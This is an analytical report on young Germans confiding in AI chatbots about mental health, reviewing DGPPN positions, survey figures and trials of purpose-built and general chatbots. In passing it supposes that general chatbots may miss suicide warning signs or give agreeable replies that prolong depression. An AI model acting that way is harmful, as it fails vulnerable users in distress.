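On 3 November 2026 the Deutsche Gesellschaft für Psychiatrie und Psychotherapie, Psychosomatik und Nervenheilkunde (DGPPN), the psychiatric association behind the figures on untreated illness, published a position paper on the use of AI in psychiatry and psychotherapy. The accompanying press release, DGPPN's *KI in der Psychiatrie* (2026), distinguishes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, which were not designed for therapy and can be dangerous for people who are ill, from purpose-built applications, which can open up new possibilities for care.

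The paper's lead author, Peter Zwanzger, heads the association's section for digital psychiatry and psychotherapy. He sees uses for AI in diagnosis, therapy and administration. *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026), a report in the German doctors' journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, includes his example of smartwatches and other wearable sensors, whose data could help detect a crisis or an impending relapse earlier. For all such uses, the association requires that the systems be safe, effective and developed especially for people with mental illness.

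Klein, who is Zwanzger's deputy in the section and directs the psychiatric clinic at the University of Lübeck, made the same distinction when the congress opened in Berlin on 25 November. According to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Chatbots bieten Risiken für psychisch kranke Menschen* (2026), he warned that generic language models could be dangerous, particularly for people with severe disorders. He was also sceptical of the excitement about AI. Many products are now labelled AI, he said, but they are often simply programs that follow fixed algorithms. These programs mainly teach psychotherapeutic knowledge and skills, and researchers have studied them intensively for years.

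Klein noted that meta-analyses of AI's effectiveness against mental disorders, which pool the results of many studies, also include work from many years ago. A favourable result may therefore rest partly on programs that have little in common with ChatGPT, which would make it weaker evidence for today's chatbots. The best-tested tool for a given patient may also contain no AI, which would weaken the case for new purpose-built AI.

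Others make the same distinction for different reasons. An article from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, Germany's large network of research institutes, says that an app is not a chatbot and that a regulated medical product differs fundamentally from a freely available coaching service, partly in the responsibility its provider bears. An expert whom the Badische Zeitung (2026) interviewed in February suggests starting with tools that accompany therapy or come before it. He can imagine AI designed for disorders that therapists treat with clearly structured exercises and exposure, such as a fear of spiders or dogs, and he hopes his colleagues will help look for such uses constructively instead of defensively. A fear of spiders is very different from a depressive episode, though, and he considers it presumptuous to predict when AI could take over full diagnosis and psychotherapy.

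On this view, people need more help than the present system provides, and software can supply some of it, but general-purpose chatbots are the wrong software because their makers did not design them for patients. Developers should therefore build AI for specific disorders and prove that it works, and clinicians should then use it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "not designed for therapy" to "unsuitable for therapy". Doctors sometimes successfully prescribe a drug for an illness it wasn't developed to treat. A tool with a narrow purpose is easier to test, but it won't necessarily work better than ChatGPT.

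The association's paper is also written from the standpoint of psychiatrists and discusses what they need to use AI responsibly in treatment. A sensor that warns of a relapse doesn't help someone who has never been to a psychiatrist. Klein did tell the congress that AI could improve care for people who currently receive no treatment, and that digital programs could help some of them. They would first have to find such a program, whereas many of them already have ChatGPT on their phones.

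### Where the views agree

None of the professionals named here recommends a general-purpose chatbot as the only treatment for depression. Wolber says AI cannot replace a therapist, though he doesn't think people should avoid it altogether. The psychologist John G. Haas argues in heise online's *Super-Eliza or sociopath?* that AI companions can help but will never replace therapy. DocCheck's commentator says AI can accompany patients but never treat them.

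The treatment view also accepts some software. The Foundation recommends approved apps and its own iFightDepression programme, so Hegerl and the DGPPN largely agree on what people should use instead of ChatGPT. They differ mainly in emphasis. Hegerl advises people to see a doctor first and mentions digital tools second, while Zwanzger and Klein put more weight on what new tools could add.

There is also agreement that research is needed. In their preprint on the April survey, Czaplicki and colleagues write of "huge potential benefits and risks", a more balanced phrase than anything in the German release. Hegerl also co-wrote *Multidisciplinary research priorities for artificial intelligence in mental health* (Linardon, Firth and colleagues, 2026), a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* with twenty authors.

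Some of the remaining disagreement arises because each side compares the chatbot with something different. Supporters of access compare it with a night alone, Hegerl with a proper diagnosis and guideline treatment, and the DGPPN with a tested application. All three could be right, since a chatbot might be better than nothing but worse than a good therapist or a good app. The advice for a particular person then depends on what they would have done without the chatbot, and on whether using it makes them less likely to look for treatment or a tested app.

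### The questions that divide them

Five disputed questions of fact remain.

1. How common is the habit? The access view treats high numbers as a sign of unmet need, and the treatment view treats them as a measure of how many people are at risk. Both readings depend on how many users really confide in a chatbot regularly, as opposed to having asked one about stress once or twice.

2. Does talking to a chatbot relieve distress or worsen it? The access view fails without some relief. The treatment view can live with short-term comfort, so long as the depression itself doesn't improve or the agreeable replies prolong it. Users' ratings can't decide between them, because a conversation can feel good and change nothing.

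3. What happens when users have suicidal thoughts? Here a rare failure could outweigh a great many pleasant conversations. Critics expect chatbots to miss warning signs or respond badly. Defenders can reply that someone who tells nobody else may at least tell a chatbot, and that it can then point them to a crisis line.

4. Do chatbots replace professional care or lead to it? For someone who uses one while waiting for therapy, it may be a bridge. For someone who stops looking for a therapist because the chatbot seems to be enough, Hegerl's warning applies in full.

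5. Are tested and regulated tools a real alternative? The product view needs them to work, and it needs people to be able to get them and to keep using them. If they work but hardly anyone opens them, the access view has a good reply, since the patients will still be talking to ChatGPT.

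## How common the habit is

Surveys since early 2025 have put the share of young people who talk to a chatbot about their problems at between 8% and 84%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the pollsters asked and whom they counted. The best-documented German comparison suggests about a third of young adults have used a chatbot for their mental health. The Foundation's 65% looks high, unless "psychological problems" includes almost any personal problem.

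### What counts as a psychological problem

The closest match to the April survey is the March 2026 Ipsos poll of 500 adults. Ipsos published the results in August, along with an extract from the questionnaire. It asked people whether they had ever used an AI chatbot for personal matters, defined as personal and interpersonal problems, settling conflicts, making decisions and getting advice, and expressly excluding general information. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, 84% said yes, compared with 57% of all adults up to 75.

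Answers to the follow-up question show how broadly people understood this. Of the young users, 54% had consulted a chatbot about physical health, 52% about money and 49% about diet. Mental health came fourth at 41%, and the questionnaire gave self-diagnosis, therapy conversations and anxieties as examples. These users made up 84% of 18- to 34-year-olds, so about a third of the whole age group (34%) had used a chatbot for their mental health at some point. If each year of age contributed equally to the sample, the age group had about 147 people and the margin of error is about eight points, so 65% is far outside that margin.

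Differences in categories could explain part of the gap. Heartbreak was a common topic in the April survey, but Ipsos counted it under relationships and published no figure for that category among the young. The figure must be 41% or less, because mental health ranked fourth. Even if no user had chosen both topics, the two together would cover at most 82% of young users, or 69% of the age group. They could reach 65% of the age group only if hardly anyone had asked a chatbot about both anxiety and a relationship, which is implausible because the two so often go together. Adding family quarrels and self-improvement makes 65% easier to reach, but "psychological problems" would then cover most of private life.

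*KI-Nutzung im privaten Alltag 2026*, a larger online survey from the same month commissioned by the health insurer Pronova BKK (2026), shows a similar gap between broad and narrow questions. Among the 3,485 adults surveyed, 74% of those aged 18 to 29 and 66% of those in their thirties had used a chatbot for at least one question about love or partnership, on a list that included ideas for a romantic date and help with a dating profile. But when AI users were asked which personal details they had ever given a chatbot, only 22% selected their emotional state (25% of women and 20% of men). That figure covers users of all ages, and young people may well be more open, but it is hard to discuss a psychological problem without mentioning how one feels.

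The polling company Ipsos BVA also asked a broad question in its early 2026 survey of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. France's data protection authority, CNIL, and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned the survey. Nearly half had used chatbots to discuss intimate or personal matters, according to Barbier and Marchandon's Reuters report, *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows*. Some of those conversations will have been about sex, friendships or parents, so the share who discussed their mental health is probably lower.

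The same survey gives a reason to be careful with phrases such as "like a friend or therapist". About 90% of the young people had used AI tools, and more than three in five of these users described AI as a "life adviser" or a "confidant". They make up at least 54% of all respondents, slightly more than the share who had ever discussed anything intimate or personal with a chatbot. If Reuters correctly reports which group each percentage refers to, some respondents called AI a life adviser or confidant without ever having discussed anything personal with it. People seem more willing to accept a flattering label for a chatbot than to report the behaviour it describes, and the April question asked about both at once.

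### From a share of AI users to a share of everyone

The 65% is a share of all respondents, whereas many other surveys count only people who already use AI. One is a survey of 14- to 25-year-olds by the polling institute forsa for the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer advice centres. More than one in four young AI users turn to chatbots with worries or personal questions, according to *Chatbots als Seelsorger bei jungen KI-Nutzern beliebt* (2026), a news report from 2 November. The article in which Döveling warns of emotional dependence describes the result as just under a third of the whole age group, and the topics as worries and health questions.

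These descriptions differ in topic and in whether the share is of chatbot users or of all young people. The second difference matters little here because 93% of young people had communicated with a chatbot in the past twelve months, according to *„Ich freue mich auf dich“* (Mulke, 2026). The forsa result is roughly 30% on either description.

To compare this with the April survey, we need to know how many people aged 16 to 39 use AI. Two German surveys provide figures by age:

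- In the Pronova BKK survey, 96% of those aged 18 to 29 and 92% of those aged 30 to 39 had at least tried a chatbot for private purposes.
- In October 2025, forsa found for the TÜV Association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, that 91% of those aged 16 to 29 and 80% of those aged 30 to 49 used generative AI. These figures come from Notebookcheck's *German study reveals the most common uses for ChatGPT* (2025).

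If the April survey's 24 year-groups are equal in size (14 up to age 29 and ten in the thirties), and if 16- and 17-year-olds use AI as much as people in their twenties, the overall share of AI users is:

- Pronova BKK: (14 × 96% + 10 × 92%) ÷ 24 ≈ 94%
- TÜV Association: (14 × 91% + 10 × 80%) ÷ 24 ≈ 86%

Dividing 65% by these shares gives 69% and 75%, so if the Foundation's figure is right, about seven in ten young AI users have confided in a chatbot about psychological problems. In the forsa survey for the vzbv, only about three in ten had confided in one about worries or personal questions, which sounds like a wider category.

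The different age ranges cannot explain the gap between 30% and 65%. If forsa's 30% holds for people aged 16 to 25, who cover ten of the 24 years of age in the April survey, then 90% of AI users aged 26 to 39 would have to have confided in a chatbot to bring the overall figure to 65%, three times the rate among the younger group. The calculation is (10 × 30% + 14 × 90%) ÷ 24 = 65%.

The time period doesn't explain the difference either. The April survey asked about a whole lifetime, which should produce a higher figure than a question about the past year. But even its 30-day share, about 49%, is well above forsa's 30%, although a one-month share should be lower than a one-year share. Even if forsa's twelve months applied only to chatbot use in general, and not to the question about worries, 30% would still be too low to be consistent with the April result.

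Two other surveys of AI users also arrive at about a third. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, asked 1,079 AI users whether there were things they confided only to AI. One in five said there were, and among those under 30 it was 32%. The same share of under-30s said that AI sometimes felt like a digital attachment figure. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*. Nearly a third of those who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The surveys asked different questions, so their agreement is partly luck, but the April survey would require a share of users roughly twice as high as any of them found.

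### How people answer, and who answers

The form of the question is probably one cause of the remaining gap. Ipsos got its 84% from a yes-or-no question and its 41% from a list of nine topics. People working through a list often tick the few things that come to mind first, while a direct question makes them search their memory for a single instance. If the Foundation asked directly whether people had *ever* talked to a chatbot about a psychological problem, a fairly high figure would be unsurprising, and many of those who said yes might not have ticked "mental health" on a list.

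The makeup of online panels may also contribute, although its effect on AI use itself seems modest. The share of AI users is higher in Pronova BKK's online sample than in forsa's sample for the TÜV Association, by five percentage points among people under 30 and roughly nine among those aged 30 to 49. Some of that difference will come from growth over five months, and some from Pronova BKK counting anyone who had ever tried a chatbot. A panel effect of a few points could not explain the gap between 30% and 65%.

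Panels may distort answers about unusual uses more than answers about AI in general. In the Pronova BKK survey, 18% of those aged 18 to 29 reported doing AI-based couples therapy with their partner. Only about two-thirds of this age group had a partner, so if they all meant their current relationship, more than a quarter of those with a partner would have done it. Some may have meant a former partner, or a single joint question to ChatGPT after a row. Others probably just clicked "yes". The same could have happened in the April survey.

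A probability sample avoids self-selection at the start because researchers invite people picked at random instead of drawing on volunteers. The best-known surveys of this kind on the subject are American. In early 2025 the research institute RAND surveyed about 1,050 people aged 12 to 21 from randomly recruited panels. McBain and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Network Open* that November. About 13% had used generative AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and the share was about 22% among those aged 18 to 21. In a later RAND survey of the same age range, the overall figure was about 19%.

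An increase from 13% to 19% is too large to be chance if the second sample was about as big as the first. If RAND also kept its wording the same, this is better evidence of growth than anything available for Germany. Use among American 18- to 21-year-olds would have gone from 22% to about 32% if it rose at the same rate, close to the 34% that the Ipsos figures imply for Germany. This comparison between countries is rough, but the inclusion of 12-year-olds and the earlier date largely explain the low American headline figure.

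Age also helps to explain the lowest German figures. Forsa surveyed 10- to 17-year-olds online for the health insurer DAK-Gesundheit (2026) from late September 2025, each together with a parent. Nearly 8% used AI to counter loneliness, according to osna.fm's *Study Shows AI Chatbots Heighten Risky Media Consumption in German Children*, and DocCheck reports that up to 10% used it to regulate negative feelings. Many ten-year-olds hardly use chatbots, while more than half of those aged 15 and over use them at least weekly. Loneliness is also only one of many reasons for confiding in a chatbot, and teenagers may be reluctant to admit to it when a parent is taking part in the same study.

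In the DAK study, over 30% of minors with depressive symptoms used AI against loneliness, about four times the share among all minors. In the study that Gawel describes, almost half of users in severe psychological distress had turned to AI for help, compared with nearly a third of all adult users. The difference was much smaller in the April survey, where 76% of people in a depressive phase had confided in a chatbot at some point, against 65% of everyone. A narrow question about using AI to cope identifies people who are struggling, but if the question also covers having once asked about exam stress, nearly everybody qualifies and the groups look alike. The small difference in April is therefore another sign that the 65% includes much casual use.

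### People with depression, and a trend that may not be one

Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe's two latest Depression Barometers appear to show that AI use among people with depression doubled in a year. In September 2025, 17% of people with depression used AI programs for information about the illness, according to the foundation's *Jeder zweite Bundesbürger informiert sich im Netz über Depression* (2025). In September 2026, more than a third used AI for self-help, as idw reported. Both samples were large, so chance does not explain the difference between the figures.

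The two percentages measure different things. In 2025, respondents reported where they look for information about depression, and their answers included AI, search engines (64%) and the websites of health insurers (28%) and of clinics or doctors (25%). In 2026, respondents reported what they do to get through a depressive phase, including using AI, structuring the day (54%) and exercising (41%). Self-help with AI included diagnosis and practical advice, which men sought more often, and conversation and emotional support, which women sought more often. A woman who told ChatGPT about her day every evening but never asked it what depression is would be counted only in the 2026 figure.

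Growth in general AI use would account for only a small part of the increase. Notebookcheck reports that 65% of people in Germany used generative AI in October 2025, and a year later the figure was four in five, according to dpa-AFX's *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026). If use among people with depression had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 17% to 21%. The rest must come from the new question, from people with depression adopting AI faster than others, or from both. The published results do not show how much each contributed.

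The line between AI and other sources has become unclear because search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the usual links. Pronova BKK told its respondents that "search engines" meant only the classic results. In the 2025 Barometer, someone who typed "am I depressed" into Google and read only the AI summary could reasonably have ticked "search engine", "AI" or both. The 17% may therefore understate how many people got information about depression from AI.

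The 2025 Barometer also included 103 adolescents aged 16 and 17. Of these, 19% (about 20 people) had used AI for information about depression, with a margin of error of almost eight points. They were a cross-section of their age group rather than a group of patients, so it is striking that their share was as high as that of adults with depression. The question was again about information, so the result doesn't show how many of them confided in a chatbot.

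A third figure for people who are ill comes from Deutschlandfunk's *Knappe Hälfte psychisch Erkrankter sucht Hilfe bei KI* (2026), a news item from 6 October about a survey of people with mental illnesses. According to the headline, just under half of them seek help from AI, but the introduction refers to many of them expecting help from it. People can expect help from a technology they have never used, so the figure may not measure actual use. It would be plausible as a measure of use, since it lies between the "more than a third" in the 2026 Barometer and the 56% of younger people with diagnosed depression who, in the April survey, had recently used a chatbot for their mental health.

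### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results from the broadest question to the narrowest. "Ever" means at any time in the respondent's life.

| Survey | What it measured | Ages and base | Period and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Use of a chatbot for personal matters | 18–34, everyone | Ever; online, March 2026, 500 adults of all ages | 84% |
| Ipsos BVA for CNIL | Discussing intimate or personal matters | 11–25, everyone, four countries | Ever; early 2026 | Nearly half |
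| forsa for vzbv | Turning to chatbots with worries or personal questions | 14–25, AI users | Chatbot use in past 12 months; autumn 2026 | More than one in four |
| April survey | Talking about own psychological problems as to a trusted friend or therapist | 16–39, everyone | Ever; online, March 2026, 2,500 people | 65% |
| April survey | The same | 16–39, everyone | Past 30 days | About 49% |
| Ipsos | Use of a chatbot for mental health | 18–34, everyone (calculated) | Ever; online, March 2026 | About 34% |
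| Pronova BKK | Telling a chatbot one's emotional state | 18 and over, AI users | Ever; online, March 2026, 2,880 users | 22% |
| RAND | AI advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 12–21, everyone, United States | Probability-based panels; first survey early 2025 | About 13%, later 19% |
| Bitkom | Confiding some things only to AI | Under 30, AI users | Current habit; 2026 | 32% |
| DAK-Gesundheit | Using AI against loneliness | 10–17, everyone | Online with a parent, autumn 2025 | Nearly 8% |
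| Barometer 2025 | Using AI for information on depression | 18–69, people with depression | September 2025, 5,196 adults | 17% |
| Barometer 2026 | Using AI for self-help | 18–69, people with depression | September 2026, 5,323 adults | More than a third |

Most young adults in Germany have discussed a private matter with a chatbot, if that includes diet and personal finances. For mental health in particular, the best estimate is about a third. This comes from a small sample, but Ipsos published its question, and the forsa result supports the estimate. The true share could be as high as half if many people did not count heartbreak or stress as "mental health" when they saw that option on a list. The 65% figure is plausible only if it covers nearly every kind of personal trouble and includes anyone who has ever had even one such conversation.

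Recent use is harder to estimate, because the Foundation's 49% is the only German figure for a single month. In the April survey, three-quarters of those who had ever used a chatbot for their mental health had done so in the past month. If the same is true of young adults in general, that would be about a quarter of the age group. The share who really confide in a chatbot lies somewhere between 17% and roughly 30%. The lower figure is the share in the April survey who have long or human-like conversations with a chatbot, and the higher is the share of under-30s who, going by Bitkom's figures, tell AI things they tell nobody else.

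Even the lower estimates amount to several million people, which is enough for both the access view and the treatment view. But these estimates weaken the idea that confiding in AI has become the normal way for young Germans to deal with distress.

### A survey that would settle it

German researchers could remove the doubts about volunteer panels by drawing a random sample from the municipal registers of residents. They would need to include people in the age range whether or not they use AI, and let them answer alone on a screen or on paper, since many will not tell an interviewer about panic attacks. About 2,000 completed questionnaires would be enough to measure a share of 30% to within two percentage points.

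The questions should be about what people did and should not compare chatbots with friends or therapists. A good sequence would start with whether the person has used a chatbot in the past 30 days, then cover which of several named problems they brought to it, on how many days, and whether they looked something up or had a conversation. A short symptom questionnaire would identify people who are depressed now, including those without a diagnosis.

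The researchers could test how much the wording matters by randomly assigning half of the respondents to the Foundation's original question and the other half to a plain one about mental health. With 1,250 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,250), or about four points. A sample the size of the April survey would therefore be more than large enough to test whether the phrase "as to a trusted friend or a therapist" accounts for a gap of thirty points.

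Establishing a trend would require asking the same questions every year, which the Foundation could do in its Barometer. Two or three fixed questions on AI, published with their answer options, would show by the second year whether the habit is growing.

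## Whether talking to a chatbot relieves or worsens distress

Testing whether chatbots help takes randomised trials, because people answering a survey cannot report how they would have felt without a chatbot. In such trials, purpose-built chatbots have moderately reduced symptoms of depression over a few weeks. The evidence on ChatGPT and similar systems is thinner and mixed. Participants in one small trial had fewer symptoms after three weeks, but a month of emotional conversations brought no benefit in a much larger one. Neither trial specifically recruited people with depression, so the effect on the patients in the April survey is still unknown.

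### Why users can be satisfied without getting better

Some of the 85% who found their conversations helpful would have felt better anyway, since depressive episodes often lift by themselves. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst. Someone who opens ChatGPT on the worst evening of the month will probably feel better the next week whatever it replies, and may well credit the chatbot.

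The ratings also come only from recent users, so, as in the comparison with psychotherapy, they leave out people who were disappointed and stopped. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot and 50 find it helpful. If 45 of those 50 still use it a few months later, but only eight of the other 50 do, a survey of current users will find 85% satisfied (45 out of 53).

Reported satisfaction also depends on the answer options. In RAND's first survey of young Americans, 92.7% of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, according to Döveling. In late 2025, the research company Surgo Health surveyed 1,340 Americans aged 13 to 24. About half of the young AI users were "neutral to negative" about the mental health support they got, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. The first figure includes lukewarm users among the satisfied,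 while the second groups them with the dissatisfied.

Ratings are also higher when people wanted to talk to a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Most people in the April survey had presumably chosen to use a chatbot too, so their ratings are a poor guide for someone who wants a therapist but uses ChatGPT because the waiting list is long.

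### Purpose-built chatbots

In a randomised trial, natural recovery happens in both groups, so any further difference between them can be attributed to the treatment. Most trials here measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms over the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. To compare results from different questionnaires, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The result is called the effect size (*d*). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, and a minus sign means fewer symptoms in the treatment group.

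The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States built on a language model and trained on therapy dialogues curated by experts. Heinz and colleagues published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The 210 adult participants had major depression (142 people), generalised anxiety, a high risk of an eating disorder, or more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use the app for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

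After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, according to an appraisal of the trial, National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Without the chatbot, people on the waiting list therefore improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks and 53% as much after eight. The app itself accounts for about 3.5 points of improvement. That is a useful gain, though smaller than the five-point fall that counts as clinically meaningful in a single patient.

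Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports a more favourable figure, an average 51% reduction in depression symptoms, which doesn't subtract the improvement in the waiting-list group. If that is the eight-week result and both groups started at the same level, symptoms in the waiting-list group fell by about 27% (51% × 4.22 ÷ 7.93). Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, also compares the results to those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but the trial didn't assign anyone to a therapist for comparison. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from Dartmouth's research centre C4TBH, calls for comparing the chatbot with an equal amount of time with a therapist in person.

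Participants also knew which group they were in. People who have just received a new app may expect to improve, while those still waiting may be disappointed, and both feelings can affect their questionnaire answers. About 27% of participants were in other treatment at the same time. Therabot's users also had a safeguard that people using ChatGPT at home do not. Staff checked the bot's replies after it had sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate responses.

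Longer use outside a trial is harder to interpret. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), users of another purpose-built system had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety over up to 12 months. However, the pilot had no randomised comparison group, and symptoms also fell over eight weeks among people on the Therabot waiting list, who had no chatbot.

### What the meta-analyses combine

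Meta-analyses of "AI" do include much older programs, as Klein warned in remarks reported by Deutsches Ärzteblatt. One of the studies they draw on is the 2017 trial of Woebot, a chatbot that followed scripted decision trees. Students who used it for two weeks had fewer depressive symptoms than students who only received information, with an effect size of about 0.44, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

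*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, reports results separately for scripted programs like this one and for those that use AI. The effect on depression was −0.59 for scripted programs and −0.52 for AI-based ones. The difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that AI makes these programs more effective.

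Two further meta-analyses give similar averages with very different degrees of certainty:

- *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds an effect of −0.40 on depression (95% confidence interval −0.62 to −0.17). Eight studies of anxiety show practically no effect (−0.03).
- *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines 11 trials with 2,220 participants and finds −0.46, but with an interval from −1.02 to 0.10, which includes no effect at all. In a future trial in a similar setting, the result could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.50 and 0.58, from a very large benefit to moderate harm.

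Much of the disagreement among the 11 trials comes from the 2017 Woebot study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which tested the oldest software. Without it, the share of variation that chance cannot explain drops from 87% to 60%, so this trial is one reason the average is so uncertain.

An effect between −0.4 and −0.6 would be worth having. It equals roughly two and a half to three and a half PHQ-9 points if scores vary as they did in the Therabot trial. But it applies mainly to programs that lead users through therapeutic exercises and can't be transferred to someone who tells Gemini about their day.

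### General-purpose chatbots

Only one of the trials here compares ordinary ChatGPT with no chatbot and measures depression. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) followed 147 English-speaking adults for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an app for solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small practical steps. A second group had nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the third only filled in questionnaires.

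Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more in both chatbot groups than in the third group, with similar effect sizes for ChatMind (−0.47) and ChatGPT (−0.44). This is the best evidence for the access view, and it challenges the product view's assumption that only tools built for therapy can help.

That result is also uncertain. A second depression questionnaire showed a much smaller effect for ChatGPT (−0.12), which could be chance, and there was no clear effect on anxiety or well-being. The researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot as a main test, and they did not correct it for the number of comparisons they made. With 60 people in the ChatGPT group and 44 in the ChatMind group, the margin of error on an effect size is about 0.4, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference between the two chatbots. Kuta and colleagues also excluded anyone in psychiatric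 treatment and recruited partly through a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company. The app's users may be unusually open to digital help.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial that is often cited in this debate, but depression was not one of its main outcomes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomised the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

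Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, a difference too small for anyone to notice. Loneliness fell a little across all groups, but so did socialising. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. The personal topics were also much milder than telling a chatbot that life seems pointless. One prompt asked ChatGPT to help the user reflect on what they were most grateful for.

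The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford addressed the question more directly in a trial of 2,028 British adults (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and randomly varied how warm and friendly the model was. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into one measure of emotional health.

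After a month, people who had discussed their emotions with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A warmer model made no difference. A separate group had talked to the AI only once. Their emotional health a month later was about the same as that of people who had a month of emotional conversations, and slightly worse than that of the politics group. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but the comparison suggests that the emotional conversations neither helped nor harmed people's emotional health.

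These results don't necessarily contradict those of Kuta and colleagues. Most adults in a cross-section of the population aren't depressed and have little room to improve, whereas people who answer an advert about mental health may have more room. Comparing a chatbot with another conversation is also a stricter test than comparing it with nothing, because both groups get attention and a daily routine. If attention and routine explain the benefit of ChatGPT, both trials' results could be correct.

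In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (0.10 standard deviations) and met more people in person, but their emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change. Most participants used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the trial provides little evidence about confiding in a chatbot. It does suggest that asking AI for practical help may replace some conversations with other people, such as asking a neighbour how to fix a bicycle.

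| Trial | What one group did | What the other did | Participants and length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Used a purpose-built chatbot | Waited | 210; 4 weeks | PHQ-9 fell 3.5 points more |
| Kuta and colleagues | Used ChatMind, which is purpose-built | Questionnaires only | 44 and 43; 3 weeks | PHQ-9: *d* = −0.47 |
| Kuta and colleagues | Used ChatGPT | Questionnaires only | 60 and 43; 3 weeks | PHQ-9: *d* = −0.44 |
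| Fang and colleagues | Discussed personal topics with ChatGPT | Chose their own topics | 981 in nine groups; 4 weeks | Loneliness 0.03 higher on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Discussed emotions with an AI model | Discussed politics with it | 2,028; 4 weeks | Emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Gave it up for one day | 625; 2 weeks | Loneliness 0.10 standard deviations lower |

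Kuta, Fang, Kirk and their colleagues all used models from 2024. Newer models may well give better advice, or be more agreeable, and these trials can't show which. The participants were also older than those in the April survey, with an average age of 38 in one trial and 40 in another.

### Depression among frequent users

Large surveys find more depression among people who use AI often. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people from spring 2025. The roughly 10% who used AI at least daily had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression than other respondents, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, income and education. The association was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24.

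Odds are easily mistaken for probabilities. Among people who used AI less than daily, 26% had at least moderate symptoms. Odds 29% higher correspond to a share of about 31%, or five more people in every hundred. HealthDay began its report by telling readers who spend hours chatting with AI, "Most likely, you are suffering from depression," although two-thirds of the daily users had milder symptoms or none.

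A survey at a single point in time can't show whether AI use or depression came first. AI use might make people more depressed, for example by replacing time with friends. Depressed people might turn to AI because they can't sleep or have nobody to talk to. Or a third factor, such as losing a job, might cause both. Perlis and colleagues write that their data fit each of these explanations equally well. They found that personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This could be because confiding in AI does harm, or because unhappy people are more likely to confide in AI.

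Surgo Health's survey gives some support to the second explanation. Young people who reported being bullied were 3.6 times as likely to belong to the group that relied most on AI emotionally. Chatbots are unlikely to cause bullying at school, so the bullying probably came before the reliance on AI. Chatbots could still have made things worse afterwards.

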